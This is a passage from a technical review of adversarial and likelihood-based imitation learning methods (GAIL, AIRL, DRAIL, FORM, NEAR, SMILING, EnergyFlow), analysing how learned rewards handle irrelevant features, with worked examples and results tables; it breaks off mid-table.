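Opening images show only the irrelevant differences that exist from the start. Żołna and colleagues acknowledge that suitable sets could be difficult or impossible to construct if a difference changes over time. For example, the demonstrator's shadow might fall across the table only when the gripper closes on the block. No opening image would contain the shadow, and a random policy would seldom or never produce it.

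The method also requires data that contains no task information, either from a stretch of each episode or from random behaviour. A recording that starts halfway through a movement has no such stretch. When the starting state is part of doing the task well, such as where to stand before throwing a ball, the opening images contain information the reward should use.

Some features are also hard to classify as relevant or irrelevant. If the demonstrator habitually pushes the blue block aside before lifting the red one, the push might be a personal quirk or a way of making room for the gripper. Opening images don't show which it is. Żołna and colleagues argue that incomplete sets still help, because each irrelevant feature they cover is one fewer for the discriminator to use.

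### Comparing groups of demonstrations

Causal-invariance methods try to identify irrelevant features from the data. They assume that the demonstrations come in groups, for example from different people, and that task-relevant features predict the expert label in the same way in every group. A feature whose relationship to the label changes from group to group may therefore be irrelevant.

Ovinnikov and Buhmann apply this idea to the discriminator with a penalty taken from invariant risk minimisation, a technique that Arjovsky and colleagues proposed for classifiers in 2019. The penalty multiplies the logit f by a dummy number w, fixed at 1, and measures whether changing w would lower the loss in each group separately:

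penalty = λ × Σ over groups (slope of the group's loss with respect to w, at w = 1)².

For a discriminator, that slope is the group's average of (D − y) × f, where f is the logit and y is 1 for expert data and 0 for imitator data. It is zero if rescaling the logit would not lower the group's loss.

Suppose the blue block is on the left in 90 per cent of one demonstrator's images, 60 per cent of another's and half of the imitator's. In the pooled demonstrations it is on the left 75 per cent of the time, so a discriminator using only this feature has a best logit for "left" of log(0.75/0.5), or about 0.41. The best logit would be 0.59 for the first demonstrator alone and 0.18 for the second. The slopes are about −0.047 and +0.047. They cancel in the pooled data, so ordinary training doesn't detect the problem, but their squares don't cancel. If both demonstrators lift the red block equally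 often, a logit based on lifting fits both groups and incurs no penalty.

The same calculation shows that the method can't help if the gripper has the expert's colour in every demonstration, because the colour then predicts the label perfectly in every group and the penalty treats it as a causal feature. The penalty also misses memorised layouts, because a network that confidently recognises each group's own recordings has a slope near zero in every group. The method therefore needs groups that differ in the irrelevant feature and agree in the relevant ones. *Learning Causally Invariant Reward Functions from Diverse Demonstrations* (Ovinnikov, Bykovets and Buhmann, 2024) lists different dynamics, different starting states and experts with different preferences as sources of this variation. The earlier paper also counts data from successive versions of the imitator's policy as different groups.

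### Tests of the invariance penalty

Ovinnikov and Buhmann tested the penalty on a task in which a point has to move to a target in two dimensions. Each of the 10 demonstrations passed through a different intermediate goal, which served as the irrelevant variation. They tried four strengths of the penalty with GAIL and with AIRL, and varied how often they updated the discriminator. The penalty gave a better average than the unpenalised version in 16 of 32 comparisons, which doesn't support their description of the benefit as consistent. The best of the four strengths beat the unpenalised version in seven of eight cases, but choosing the best strength after seeing the results favours the penalty.

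Results were better on simulated walking and running, where the invariance penalty beat both the plain method and an ordinary gradient penalty in 15 of 16 comparisons. For the four-legged "ant" robot, GAIL trained on stored experience scored about 2,160 without a penalty, 3,290 with a gradient penalty and 4,290 with the invariance penalty. However, the spread between runs was often large. These tasks also had no added irrelevant features, so the gains may come from ordinary regularisation.

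The 2024 paper moves from imitation to reward recovery, in which a new policy trains from scratch on the finished reward. In one experiment, five groups of experts travelled to the right across a grid by different routes. Standard training produced a reward that closely followed the recorded routes. Adding a smoothness penalty made the reward simpler but lost the general preference for moving right, whereas the invariance penalty recovered that preference. This is the most direct evidence that an invariance penalty can capture something a smoothness penalty misses, although the grid is tiny and the comparison is visual.

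Ovinnikov and colleagues then learned rewards for five simulated robots and retrained policies under altered physics. When they used AIRL and changed the robot's body mass, the two-legged walker scored about −3 with the unpenalised reward, 3,390 with a smoothness penalty and 4,160 with the invariance penalty. On the one-legged hopper, the two penalties performed about equally well, scoring about 3,380 with smoothness and 3,330 with invariance. The best penalty strength varied from robot to robot, which they identify as the method's main limitation. They also found that the penalty had no significant effect during adversarial imitation itself, which weakens the earlier paper's case for using it as an imitation method.

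### Building the discriminator from a diffusion model

Other researchers have replaced the discriminator's architecture with a diffusion model, which learns to remove noise from data. During training, the model predicts the random noise that was mixed into each example. A low prediction error suggests that an example resembles the training data.

*DiffAIL* uses this error, L, to define the discriminator as

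D(s, a) = exp(−L(s, a)).

Training lowers L on the expert's state-action pairs and raises it on the imitator's, so D approaches 1 for expert pairs and 0 for imitator pairs. In the test on unseen expert trajectories mentioned earlier, the DiffAIL discriminator classified between 93 and 99 per cent of the pairs as expert, depending on the task, and GAIL's classified between 82 and 91 per cent. DiffAIL's learned return also had a correlation of at least 0.97 with the true return on all four tasks. GAIL's correlations ranged from −0.89 to 0.97, so on one task its learned return mostly fell as the true return rose.

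Lai, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diffusion-Reward Adversarial Imitation Learning*, identify a weakness in this design. D exceeds 0.5 only when L is below log 2, about 0.69, wherever the real boundary between expert and imitator may lie. Their own method, DRAIL, gives the diffusion model a label, "expert" or "imitator", and computes the error under each. With σ for the function that turns a logit into a probability, the discriminator is

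D = σ(L_imitator − L_expert).

If a state-action pair has an error of 0.8 under the expert label and 1.8 under the imitator label, DRAIL gives it a D of 0.73. A DiffAIL discriminator with an error of 0.8 would give 0.45 and classify the pair as the imitator's, because it has no second error to compare with the first. DRAIL's reward, like AIRL's, is the estimated log ratio, which here is the difference between the two errors.

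Lai and colleagues tested DRAIL in conditions that the demonstrations covered poorly. In some tasks, they trained the imitator with up to twice as much random variation in starting positions and goals as the expert had faced. In a maze, they reduced the share of possible starts and goals that appeared in the demonstrations. The table shows some of the success rates in per cent.

| Test | Cloning | GAIL | DiffAIL | DRAIL |
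|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing a block, same variation as expert | 96 | 94 | 98 | 98 |
| Pushing a block, double variation | 64 | 17 | 41 | 99 |
| Rotating a block in the hand, double variation | 85 | 43 | 95 | 93 |
| Maze, all starts and goals covered | 91 | 95 | 98 | 98 |
| Maze, a quarter covered | 53 | 33 | 90 | 91 |
| Ant walking to a goal, most variation | 17 | 30 | 14 | 30 |

GAIL deteriorated sharply in the pushing and maze tasks, while DRAIL hardly changed. But at the highest level of variation in the ant task, DRAIL only matched GAIL. With no variation in that task, behavioural cloning was well ahead of both, at 96 per cent against 83 for DRAIL.

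### Smoother is not the same as more selective

These tests vary the position of the block to be pushed and the place it has to go. Both are part of the task, so a good reward should respond to them sensibly even when their values are new. Ignoring an irrelevant feature, such as a blue block, is a different requirement. A discriminator could score unfamiliar block positions smoothly and still give a lower score to every image that contains the wrong gripper.

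Nothing in a diffusion discriminator prevents it from relying on irrelevant features. If the imitator's gripper has its own colour, a DRAIL model can reconstruct that colour well under the imitator label and badly under the expert label. The difference between the two errors then lowers the reward for everything the imitator does. DRAIL's unbounded reward would reduce the harm when episodes have a fixed length, but the relevant part of the reward would still be harder to learn.

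The main experiments on DiffAIL and DRAIL include no such feature, so they do not show how either method would handle one. Of the methods in this section, the clearest tests are of TRAIL and the generic limits that Żołna and colleagues ran beside it, using camera images with extra objects and a recoloured gripper. The varied routes in the invariance studies are a milder test because they reflect the experts' habits rather than the appearance of the scene. It should be possible to combine TRAIL with DRAIL, since TRAIL changes only the discriminator's loss and DRAIL trains with the usual classification loss.

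Later work has mostly used diffusion discriminators to improve the quality of movement. In *Latent Conditioned Loco-Manipulation Using Motion Priors* (2025), Stępień, Kourdis and colleagues used DRAIL's discriminator to train legged robots, including a real four-legged one, to walk and reach for things. They judged by eye that the motions were better and closer to the demonstrations than with a standard discriminator. In *DPAIL* (2025), Choi, Jeong and colleagues tested several methods on demonstrations of a simulated robot running both forwards and backwards. Imitators trained with DiffAIL and DRAIL scored well but showed almost no variety in direction. Choi and colleagues attribute this to the simple form of the policy, which a better discriminator does not change.

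### Changing how the log ratio becomes a reward

Chirra and colleagues left the discriminator alone and searched for a better way to turn its log ratio ℓ into a reward. A language model proposed formulas by combining and altering existing ones. The researchers trained an imitator with each of 200 candidates on the simplified *Space Invaders* and kept those whose behaviour came closest to the expert's. The winner was

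r(ℓ) = 0.5 × σ(ℓ) × (tanh(ℓ) + 1),

which rises in an S-shape from 0 to 1. On the game used for the search, it improved the score by 12.5 per cent over GAIL's reward. It also beat the standard rewards on two other arcade games and, by most measures, on simulated robots. Its advantage depended on the discriminator's regularisation. GAIL's own reward did better in two of five cases, one of them the case with no regulariser at all.

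A formula of this kind can only reshape the log ratio it receives, including any contribution from irrelevant features. The discovered reward is more sensitive to a large negative offset than GAIL's. When the log ratio ℓ is far below zero, GAIL's reward shrinks like exp(ℓ) and the discovered one like exp(3ℓ). In the earlier example of good and bad behaviour with task terms of 1 and −1, the discovered reward separates the two by about 0.61 without an offset. An offset of −6 reduces that gap to about 0.0000003, whereas GAIL's reward still leaves a gap of 0.0058. The steep drop that filters out near-random play in *Space Invaders* would therefore leave an imitator with the wrong gripper colour almost nothing to learn from.

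## How does a reward built from generative models work without a discriminator?

The methods in the last section keep the discriminator and try to stop it from using the wrong features. The Future Observation Reward Model (FORM), from Jaegle and colleagues, trains no classifier. Its reward is the difference between two effect models, one of the expert and one of the imitator. Each model trains on only one data set, so neither learns to distinguish the expert from the imitator.

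### From matching sequences to a reward for each step

Let X = (x₀, x₁, x₂, …) be the observations from one episode. The imitator's policy and environment together give each sequence a probability pᴵ(X), and the expert's give it pᴱ(X). No actions appear in X, because each probability already sums over all the actions that could have produced the sequence. FORM looks for the policy that minimises the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence from imitator to expert:

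KL = E_imitator[log pᴵ(X) − log pᴱ(X)].

This is never negative, and it is zero only if the imitator and the expert produce each sequence with the same probability. The average is over the imitator's own sequences, which suits reinforcement learning because the policy generates them.

Minimising the divergence is the same as maximising the average of log pᴱ(X) − log pᴵ(X), so Jaegle and colleagues treat this difference as the return. The chain rule of probability splits each term into steps:

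log p(X) = log p(x₀) + log p(x₁ | x₀) + log p(x₂ | x₀, x₁) + …

The policy has no influence on the first observation, so the x₀ term drops out. If each prediction needs only the last observation, what remains is a sum of rewards of the form

rₜ = log pᴱ(xₜ | xₜ₋₁) − log pᴵ(xₜ | xₜ₋₁).

Conditioning on a longer history works the same way. Dropping the x₀ term already helps with one problem from the red-block task, where a discriminator could distinguish expert data by its 100 starting layouts. Without that term, the reward scores only what happens after the starting layout, not how likely the layout was.

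### What the two terms do

The first term is high when the imitator's latest observation is likely under the expert's model, given the previous one. The second term, averaged over the imitator's behaviour, is the entropy of the next observation, so it rewards variety. Jaegle and colleagues compare it to the entropy bonus that many reinforcement learning algorithms use.

Suppose the demonstrator steers the gripper round the left side of the green block in 70 per cent of the demonstrations and round the right side in the other 30 per cent. The table shows the average of each term for three policies.

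| Imitator's policy | First term | Second term | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always left | −0.36 | 0 | −0.36 |
| Left half the time | −0.78 | +0.69 | −0.09 |
| Left 70 per cent of the time | −0.61 | +0.61 | 0 |

With the first term alone, the best policy would always go left. With both terms, the best policy reproduces the expert's proportions.

The second term also cancels randomness in the environment. If the red block wobbles unpredictably whenever the gripper touches it, any particular wobble has a low probability under both models, so the difference between the two terms stays the same.

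Averaged over the imitator's possible next observations, the reward is a negative KL divergence, so it is never above zero. FORM therefore has the same bias as the reward log D towards ending episodes early, which avoids further penalties. In the tasks Jaegle and colleagues used, episodes last 1,000 steps, so the agent cannot end them early.

### When each model trains

Training starts with the expert's model and then repeats steps 2 to 5:

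1. Fit the expert's effect model to the demonstrations by maximising the average of log pᴱ(xₜ | xₜ₋₁), then freeze it.
2. Run the current policy and store its experience in a replay buffer.
3. Draw transitions from the buffer and compute their rewards with both models as they now stand.
4. Update the policy by reinforcement learning on these rewards.
5. Update the imitator's effect model by maximising the average of log pᴵ(xₜ | xₜ₋₁) on imitator data.

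The imitator's model is always slightly out of date because the policy keeps changing and the buffer also holds older behaviour. Jaegle and colleagues acknowledge that the objective is best suited to fresh experience, but they found training stable on moderately old data.

The expert's model has the opposite problem, because it stays fixed while scoring behaviour that the demonstrations may not contain. Jaegle and colleagues found that it needed moderate regularisation, and they suspect that log pᴱ would otherwise fall towards minus infinity on unfamiliar transitions. They used weight decay, trained the models partly on their own predictions, and had them predict up to five steps ahead. They also found that the expert model's likelihood on its training data poorly predicted how well the imitator would do, so they had to train an imitator with each expert model to evaluate it.

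### Why ordinary reinforcement learning is enough

FORM's return contains pᴵ, which depends on the policy itself. Reinforcement learning normally treats the reward as a number that comes from outside, so it would seem to miss part of the effect of changing the policy. Jaegle and colleagues prove that it misses nothing. Write R for the return and ∇ for the gradient with respect to the policy's parameters. Then

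∇E[R] = E[R × Σₜ ∇log π(aₜ | xₜ)] + E[∇R].

The first part is the standard policy gradient, which makes actions more likely when a high return goes with them. The second part covers changes in the formula for R. The expert's model does not depend on the policy, so only −log pᴵ(X) could contribute, and its average gradient is zero:

E[∇log pᴵ(X)] = Σ pᴵ(X) × ∇pᴵ(X) / pᴵ(X) = ∇ Σ pᴵ(X) = ∇1 = 0.

The sums run over all possible sequences. In the example with the green block, let θ be the probability of going left. The slope of log pᴵ with respect to θ is 1/θ for a left turn and −1/(1 − θ) for a right turn. Weighting each slope by its probability and adding the results gives 1 − 1 = 0.

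Any standard algorithm can therefore train the policy without passing gradients through either effect model or the physics. The proof assumes that pᴵ is the policy's exact current distribution. In practice, pᴵ is a fitted model that lags behind the policy, so some bias can remain.

Jaegle and colleagues stress that FORM is not adversarial, because they derive it from a divergence rather than from a contest between two players. The distinction is less sharp than this suggests. Write q for the imitator's effect model. Fitting q by maximum likelihood lowers the average of log pᴱ − log q, while the policy's updates raise it, so the procedure also has the form of a two-player game:

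max over π, min over q:  E_imitator[log pᴱ(X) − log q(X)].

The important difference from GAIL is that q trains only on the imitator's behaviour, so learning a feature that separates imitator from expert doesn't lower its loss.

### The argument for robustness

Jaegle and colleagues explain FORM's robustness by comparing it with a discriminator that receives pairs of successive observations. The log ratio for a pair splits into two parts:

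log[pᴱ(xₜ₋₁, xₜ) / pᴵ(xₜ₋₁, xₜ)] = log[pᴱ(xₜ | xₜ₋₁) / pᴵ(xₜ | xₜ₋₁)] + log[pᴱ(xₜ₋₁) / pᴵ(xₜ₋₁)].

The first part is FORM's reward. The second part compares how often the expert and the imitator visit the observation at the start of the pair. If that observation contains a feature that never occurred in the demonstrations, pᴱ(xₜ₋₁) is close to zero and the whole log ratio approaches minus infinity, however good the transition was. The paper argues that noise makes such features inevitable, and that they make it hard for a discriminator to focus on differences the agent can control. When a discriminator receives single observations, as in the paper's main experiments, the entire log ratio is a comparison of how often the expert and the imitator visit an observation.

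According to the paper, matching the expert's occupancy guarantees matching its policy only if each observation captures the full state. With noisy or incomplete observations, GAIL still trains the policy to match the occupancy of every noise dimension, and it usually succeeds.

### Does the argument hold?

FORM leaves out a term that can be very large, but its size doesn't necessarily make it harmful. When the second part of the log ratio reflects an irrelevant feature that the agent can't control, it is an offset like v in the earlier derivation. If the reward is the exact log ratio and episodes have a fixed length, this offset doesn't change which behaviour is best.

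GAIL suffers from its flattened reward and from the weak training signal that remains once the discriminator can classify by the irrelevant feature. For example, a discriminator that has learned the gripper's colour has almost no loss left to reduce. FORM avoids both problems, as much because of how it estimates the log ratio as because of the term it leaves out. The loss for its effect models covers every part of the next observation, so they still have to learn where the red block goes.

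Leaving out the second part also discards information about the task. Suppose the arm drifts over to the green block and stays there. A discriminator can penalise every step spent in a place the expert avoided. FORM penalises the unlikely move that took the arm there, but after that the expert's model has to predict from observations unlike any in its training data. If it has learned that things mostly stay where they are, hovering above the green block is penalised only slightly. In practice the reward therefore depends on how the model extrapolates, although in theory an imitator that starts where the expert does and matches all its transitions also matches its occupancy.

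How well FORM ignores an irrelevant feature depends on how that feature behaves over time. The colour of the table, for example, stays the same throughout an episode, so a good effect model copies it from one observation to the next. Both models then predict the colour with near certainty, and the difference between them is about zero, even for a colour that never appeared in the demonstrations. Jaegle and colleagues held their distractors fixed within each episode, so their experiments test this favourable case.

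But the model has to learn to copy. If the table was brown in every demonstration, a network that always predicts brown fits the data as well as one that copies the colour. On a white table, the first network is wrong at every step, and the penalty can be very large. The paper's models predict with mixtures of Gaussians whose standard deviations can be as small as 0.0001. At that width, an error of 0.01 in a single number lowers the log-probability by 5,000. A constant penalty would not change which behaviour is best, but one that varied even slightly with the arm's position could outweigh the rest of the reward. The recoloured gripper would pose the same problem, because it had only one colour in the demonstrations.

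An irrelevant feature can also affect the model's predictions for other features. If demonstrations on a brown table happen to show a particular way of lifting, the expert's model can learn to predict that way of lifting whenever the table is brown. Conditioning on the last observation does not prevent this spurious association.

Features that change at every step are harder still. For example, a warning lamp might flash at random and be lit in 1 per cent of the expert's observations but 50 per cent of the imitator's. The last observation doesn't help to predict the lamp, so it adds log(0.01/0.5), or −3.9, to the reward when it is lit and log(0.99/0.5), or 0.7, when it is dark. The best behaviour stays the same, but the reward jumps by 4.6 at random. Over 200 steps, this adds noise with a standard deviation of about 32 to the undiscounted return. The agent can average out the noise with enough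 experience, but it will learn more slowly. If the agent can turn the camera away from the lamp, it earns more reward by doing so, even though this is the wrong behaviour. If the lamp flashes equally often in both settings, its two terms cancel and it adds nothing to the reward.

### NEAR: energies learned from noisy data

FORM's models have to assign a proper probability to every possible next observation. Later methods avoid this requirement by using models that learn by removing noise from data. Much of this work studies simulated human figures and uses Adversarial Motion Priors (AMP; Peng et al., 2021) as the baseline.

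AMP trains a discriminator on pairs of successive states to distinguish the policy's motion from recorded motion clips. It turns the discriminator's output into a reward for moving in the recorded style and combines this with a separate reward for the task, such as reaching a target. According to *FMP* (2026), a paper on humanoid control, learned priors of this kind leave the task reward to determine which motion to use and when.

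Diwan, Urain and colleagues (2025), in *Noise-Conditioned Energy-Based Annealed Rewards (NEAR)*, show how unstable AMP's reward can be. They trained a figure to walk, paused the policy at several points and continued to train the discriminator. The rewards for the unchanged policy still varied widely, though less at later points in training. When they retrained the discriminator against a paused policy, it reached perfect accuracy within 75 iterations, and its scores for the policy's motion dropped to zero.

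Their own method, NEAR, replaces the discriminator with an energy function e(x). In their convention, e is higher the more closely a pair of successive states x resembles the expert's data. To train it, they add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to an expert pair x, which gives a noisy pair x′. They then fit the slope of e at x′ to

(x − x′) / σ²,

which points from the noisy pair back to the original. A network that gets these slopes right has learned the log density of the noisy expert data, up to an unknown constant.

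A large σ spreads the noisy data far enough from the demonstrations to give an untrained policy a useful reward, but a small σ makes the energy describe the expert more exactly. Diwan and colleagues therefore use 50 noise levels between 20 and 0.01. Training starts with the largest and moves to the next smaller one when the policy's average return has risen by a set percentage. It moves back if the return falls by the same percentage.

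In the implementation, however, all 50 energy functions are the output of one network divided by the level's σ. Every level therefore ranks motions in the same order, and each step down multiplies the energy by about 1.17. This may be why switching levels made little difference to walking and running. On a harder task, holding a crane pose, switching levels reduced the average error from 1.38 at a fixed level to 0.94, but results at the fixed level varied a lot between runs.

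The table compares NEAR with AMP, using policies trained only on each method's learned reward. The error is the average distance in metres between the imitator's pose and the expert's, after correcting for differences in timing.

| Motion | Clips | NEAR | AMP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walking | 74 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| Running | 26 | 0.62 | 0.65 |
| Left punch | 19 | 0.37 | 0.32 |
| Crane pose | 3 | 0.94 | 0.82 |
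| Mummy-style walk | 1 | 0.66 | 0.41 |
| Spin kick | 1 | 0.78 | 0.58 |

NEAR does about as well as AMP with many clips and worse with few. Diwan and colleagues attribute this to NEAR having to capture the data's whole distribution, which takes more examples than classifying the data, as AMP does. The motions with many clips also differ from those with few, so the table doesn't establish the cause. In four of the six tasks, NEAR matched the smoothness of the expert's motion more closely than AMP did. When they added a reward for running to a target, NEAR also earned a higher task return than AMP, 1.74 against −0.15.

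NEAR has no model of the imitator, so its reward lacks the entropy term that makes FORM reproduce the expert's full range of behaviour. Diwan and colleagues report a possibly related weakness. If the recordings contain a movement and its reverse equally often, the policy tends to settle into a poor local optimum, perhaps by moving back and forth between a few states.

Score-Matching Motion Priors (SMP), which Mu and colleagues introduced in 2025, also keep the model frozen. *Learning Context-Aware Motion Priors for Humanoid Control* (2026) describes it as a diffusion model trained on reference motions, independently of any task. SMP scores the policy by adding noise to the policy's output and having the frozen model predict that noise. It averages the prediction error over a fixed set of noise levels and, as *ExpertGen* (2026) explains, converts the average to a bounded reward. A frozen model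 can serve many tasks, but not all recent methods use one. *Flow-Matched Motion Priors* (2026) fits its reward during training by learning how to transport the current policy's motions to the demonstrations.

### SMILING: comparing two denoising errors

Wu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Diffusing States and Matching Scores*, bring back a model of the imitator. Their method, SMILING, compares the distributions of states that the expert and the imitator visit. It does so through their scores. The score of a distribution is the gradient of its log density, which points towards more likely data. SMILING's measure of distance is

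D = E[‖∇log pᴵ(noisy state) − ∇log pᴱ(noisy state)‖²],

where the average runs over the imitator's states with different amounts of added noise.

The obvious way to compute D is to fit a model to each score and subtract one from the other. Wu and colleagues show that this can go badly wrong, because the formula multiplies any error in the imitator's model by a difference that has no upper limit. They instead compare how well the two models predict the added noise ε:

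cost(s) = E[‖ε̂ᴱ − ε‖² − ‖ε̂ᴵ − ε‖²].

Here ε̂ᴱ and ε̂ᴵ are the noise predictions of the expert's model and the imitator's model. Even a perfect model can't predict random noise exactly, and subtracting the imitator model's error removes this unavoidable part. If the expert's model has an error of 0.9 on a state and the imitator's has 0.6, the cost is 0.3. Once the imitator visits the same states as the expert, the two errors should be equal on average.

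This cost has the same form as DRAIL's reward with the sign reversed. But DRAIL trains one model to classify, whereas SMILING fits two models, each to its own data, by ordinary regression. SMILING trains the expert's model once, in advance, and retrains the imitator's model in every round on states from all earlier policies. Wu and colleagues describe this as a two-player zero-sum game, in which updates to the imitator's model raise the cost and updates to the policy lower it. FORM has the same structure.

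Earlier bounds on the loss in return for comparable methods shrink in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the number of expert states. SMILING's proven bound shrinks in proportion to 1/N when either the expert's or the learned policy's return varies little between episodes, so four times as much data cuts it to a quarter instead of a half. The proof assumes that the networks can represent the true scores, and the faster rate also leaves out errors from limited computation.

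The experiments compared SMILING with the GAIL variant of Kostrikov and colleagues. Both used the same reinforcement learning algorithm and network size, so the comparison isolates the learned reward fairly well. Each learned from 5,000 expert states from five episodes, without actions. SMILING clearly outperformed the other methods on five of six simulated tasks, which included making a human figure crawl through a tunnel and walk between poles. On humanoid walking, SMILING came close to the expert with 5,000 expert states, while the discriminator-based GAIL variant needed 25,000.

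This fits the earlier evidence that discriminators memorise small sets of demonstrations. Wu and colleagues suggest another cause, which is that a score can be a simpler function than a discriminator. For two Gaussian distributions, each score is linear in the state but the ideal discriminator is not. When they restricted both methods to linear networks on a running task, the discriminator-based method learned more slowly and less reliably than before, while SMILING remained effective. With normal networks, the discriminator-based method had learned faster at first, then became unstable.

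### Rewards recovered from diffusion policies

A diffusion policy is a form of behavioural cloning that produces an action by starting from random noise and removing the noise in steps. Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Recovering Hidden Reward in Diffusion-Based Policies*, prove that such a policy implicitly contains information about the expert's reward. They assume that the expert chooses actions with probability

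π(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a)/α) / Z(s).

Q(s, a) is the long-term value of taking action a in state s, α controls how random the expert is, and Z(s) makes the probabilities add up to one. Taking the logarithm and then the gradient with respect to the action removes Z(s):

∇ₐQ(s, a) = α ∇ₐlog π(a | s).

The gradient on the right is the score that a diffusion policy learns for denoising. Integrating it gives Q up to an unknown offset c(s) for each state. The demonstrations therefore show which actions the expert prefers in a given state, but not which states are better.

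EnergyFlow trains a network that outputs a single number, the energy, and uses its slope as the direction for removing noise. If a network outputs the directions directly, they may not be the slope of any function. They could then imply circular preferences, with action a preferred to b, b to c, and c to a.

When reinforcement learning uses the energy as a reward, the agent can gain by moving to states with a favourable offset c(s). Ji and colleagues cancel c(s) by comparing each action's energy with the average energy of 16 random actions in the same state. A standard result on reward shaping guarantees that subtracting the state's own long-term value from Q would leave the best policy unchanged. That guarantee does not cover subtracting the average over random actions, which gives extra reward in states where a random action would be especially bad.

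Ji and colleagues used the centred reward to train new policies for 200,000 steps on two simulated tasks, fitting a nut onto a peg and passing a hammer between two arms. Success rates came close to those with a detailed hand-written reward. Performance with the uncentred energy levelled off early, which they attribute to the agent staying in common states instead of making progress. Combining the centred reward with a reward for success gave the best results. Success also depended on the noise level at which they evaluated the energy. On the nut task, it was about 95 per cent at a low level and 73 per cent at the highest they tried.

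When used directly as a policy, EnergyFlow succeeded in an average of 93.8 per cent of trials across five tasks, compared with 91.2 per cent for an ordinary diffusion policy and 66.5 per cent for NEAR. The gap between EnergyFlow and NEAR is weak evidence of which reward is better, because EnergyFlow copied the expert's actions while NEAR's policy had to learn by trial and error. *Loop-Free Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Value Recovery with Q-Score Matching* (2026) also recovers a reward from a diffusion policy. It doesn't alternate between updating the reward and the policy.

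### Irrelevant features in the later methods

Jaegle and colleagues tested FORM with irrelevant features, but the papers on NEAR, SMILING and EnergyFlow report no such test. Ji and colleagues tested EnergyFlow under distribution shift by moving the objects and targets, but these are part of the task, and the test measured the cloned policy rather than the reward. The designs of the three methods still give some indication of how each would respond to irrelevant features.

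NEAR's energy scores a pair of states as a whole, so it includes the part of the log ratio that FORM leaves out. NEAR has no model of the imitator to cancel the effect of an unfamiliar feature. However, Diwan and colleagues subtract a measure of the policy's recent average reward before using the energy. This would largely remove a constant offset, such as the effect of a recoloured gripper, but not one that varies between episodes.

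SMILING compares how often expert and imitator visit each state, so the argument for FORM's robustness counts against it as much as against GAIL. However, its cost function doesn't flatten out, and both its models still have to learn about the red block even if the gripper's colour differs. Wu and colleagues rescale the costs in each batch to a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.1. This removes a constant offset, but if an irrelevant feature varied strongly within a batch, it would account for most of the variation in the rescaled costs and leave little for the task.

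EnergyFlow is the most likely of these methods to ignore irrelevant visual details, because it compares actions within a single state. If the gripper's colour doesn't help predict the expert's action, it should affect only c(s), which the centring removes. Behavioural cloning learns the same conditional probability of actions given states, and in the experiments of Żołna and colleagues neither the extra blocks nor the recoloured gripper affected it. But unlike FORM, NEAR and SMILING, EnergyFlow needs recordings of the expert's actions.

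## Do likelihood rewards ignore irrelevant features better than discriminators do?

Jaegle and colleagues tested this directly by adding meaningless digits to the observations of FORM and of several discriminator-based methods. FORM kept working at noise settings where the discriminator-based methods deteriorated badly. It is less clear how much of this advantage comes from using likelihoods, because the methods also differed in other ways.

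### The experiment

Jaegle and colleagues compared the methods on 13 tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, whose simulated bodies include a reaching arm, a running "cheetah" and a humanoid. The observations are lists of 6 to 78 numbers, such as joint positions and velocities, rather than images. For each task, they trained an expert on the true reward and recorded 1,000 episodes of 1,000 steps. Every imitation method learned from the same recordings, with three random seeds per setting. The main baseline was GAIfO, whose discriminator takes one observation at a time. FORM and GAIfO used the same reinforcement learning algorithm and policy network.

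The irrelevant feature is a string of N binary digits added to every observation. The string stays the same throughout an episode and has no effect on the task. In the demonstrations, it comes from a fixed pool of M patterns, but while the imitator trains, it can be any of the 2ᴺ possible patterns. The strings stand in for something like the background of a room, where the expert has worked in a few rooms and the imitator may have to work in any. A larger N makes more of the observation irrelevant, and a smaller M means the demonstrations cover fewer of the patterns the imitator will meet. The experiment used N = 8 and N = 16, with M ranging from 1 to 1,000.

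Jaegle and colleagues chose the Control Suite over the more common Gym benchmark because its episodes have a fixed length and widely varying starting positions. Some Gym tasks end when the robot falls, so an imitator can score well with any reward that favours long episodes. Gym robots also start in nearly the same position every time, so the tasks require little generalisation.

### Results without noise

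The table shows average returns on six of the tasks before any noise was added. A return can't exceed 1,000. "Penalty" means a gradient penalty on the discriminator, and "both" means that penalty plus a variational bottleneck.

| Task | Expert | Cloning | GAIfO | GAIfO, penalty | GAIfO, both | FORM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher Hard | 981 | 892 | 819 | 784 | 891 | 957 |
| Cheetah Run | 931 | 228 | 608 | 921 | 918 | 828 |
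| Hopper Stand | 966 | 534 | 400 | 749 | 891 | 816 |
| Walker Run | 952 | 109 | 950 | 948 | 949 | 942 |
| Humanoid Stand | 906 | 781 | 5 | 856 | 864 | 705 |
| Humanoid Run | 737 | 54 | 1 | 683 | 692 | 691 |

GAIfO without regularisation failed completely on all three humanoid tasks. With a gradient penalty, it beat FORM on eight of the 13 tasks, lost on four and tied on one, although their scores were within 10 points on six tasks. FORM therefore has no general advantage on clean data, so better imitation overall can't by itself explain any advantage it has under noise.

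### Results with noise

With N = 8, FORM maintained its performance as the pool shrank to 10 patterns, while GAIfO with a gradient penalty dropped significantly. With N = 16, the penalised GAIfO deteriorated more severely, even with 100 patterns in the pool, but FORM still performed well on most tasks. Adding a variational bottleneck to GAIfO did not help much, as it remained sensitive to the noise with or without the penalty.

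FORM's exception was Humanoid Stand with N = 16. FORM was already weak on this task, scoring 705 without noise against 781 for behavioural cloning. The number of state variables can't fully explain the exception, because FORM coped with the quadruped, which has more of them than the humanoid (78 against 67).

Behavioural cloning held up well on Humanoid Stand. It generally scored below FORM on the noisy tasks, but it also did so on 11 of the 13 clean ones, so its lower scores don't show that it is sensitive to noise. Cloning also faces a harder test in one respect, because a cloned policy trains only on patterns from the pool and then has to act on new ones, whereas the policies of FORM and GAIfO train on the full range of patterns.

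On Walker Run, with N = 8 and M = 10, Jaegle and colleagues trained imitators with two patterns, one from the pool and one that never appeared in the demonstrations. FORM earned good returns with both. The penalised GAIfO's behaviour depended heavily on the pattern, and it largely failed at the task.

### How well does the noise identify the expert?

The count below is this report's own. Suppose a classifier reads only the noise and labels an observation "expert" if its pattern is in the pool. It is right about all the expert data, and wrong only about imitator data that happen to carry a pool pattern. If the two data sets are the same size and the M patterns are distinct and equally common, its accuracy is

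1 − M / 2ᴺ⁺¹.

The last column of the table gives the number of bits needed to specify which patterns are in the pool, which is log₂ of the number of possible pools. This roughly measures how much a discriminator has to memorise.

| N | M | Accuracy from noise alone | Imitator episodes with a pool pattern | Bits to specify the pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
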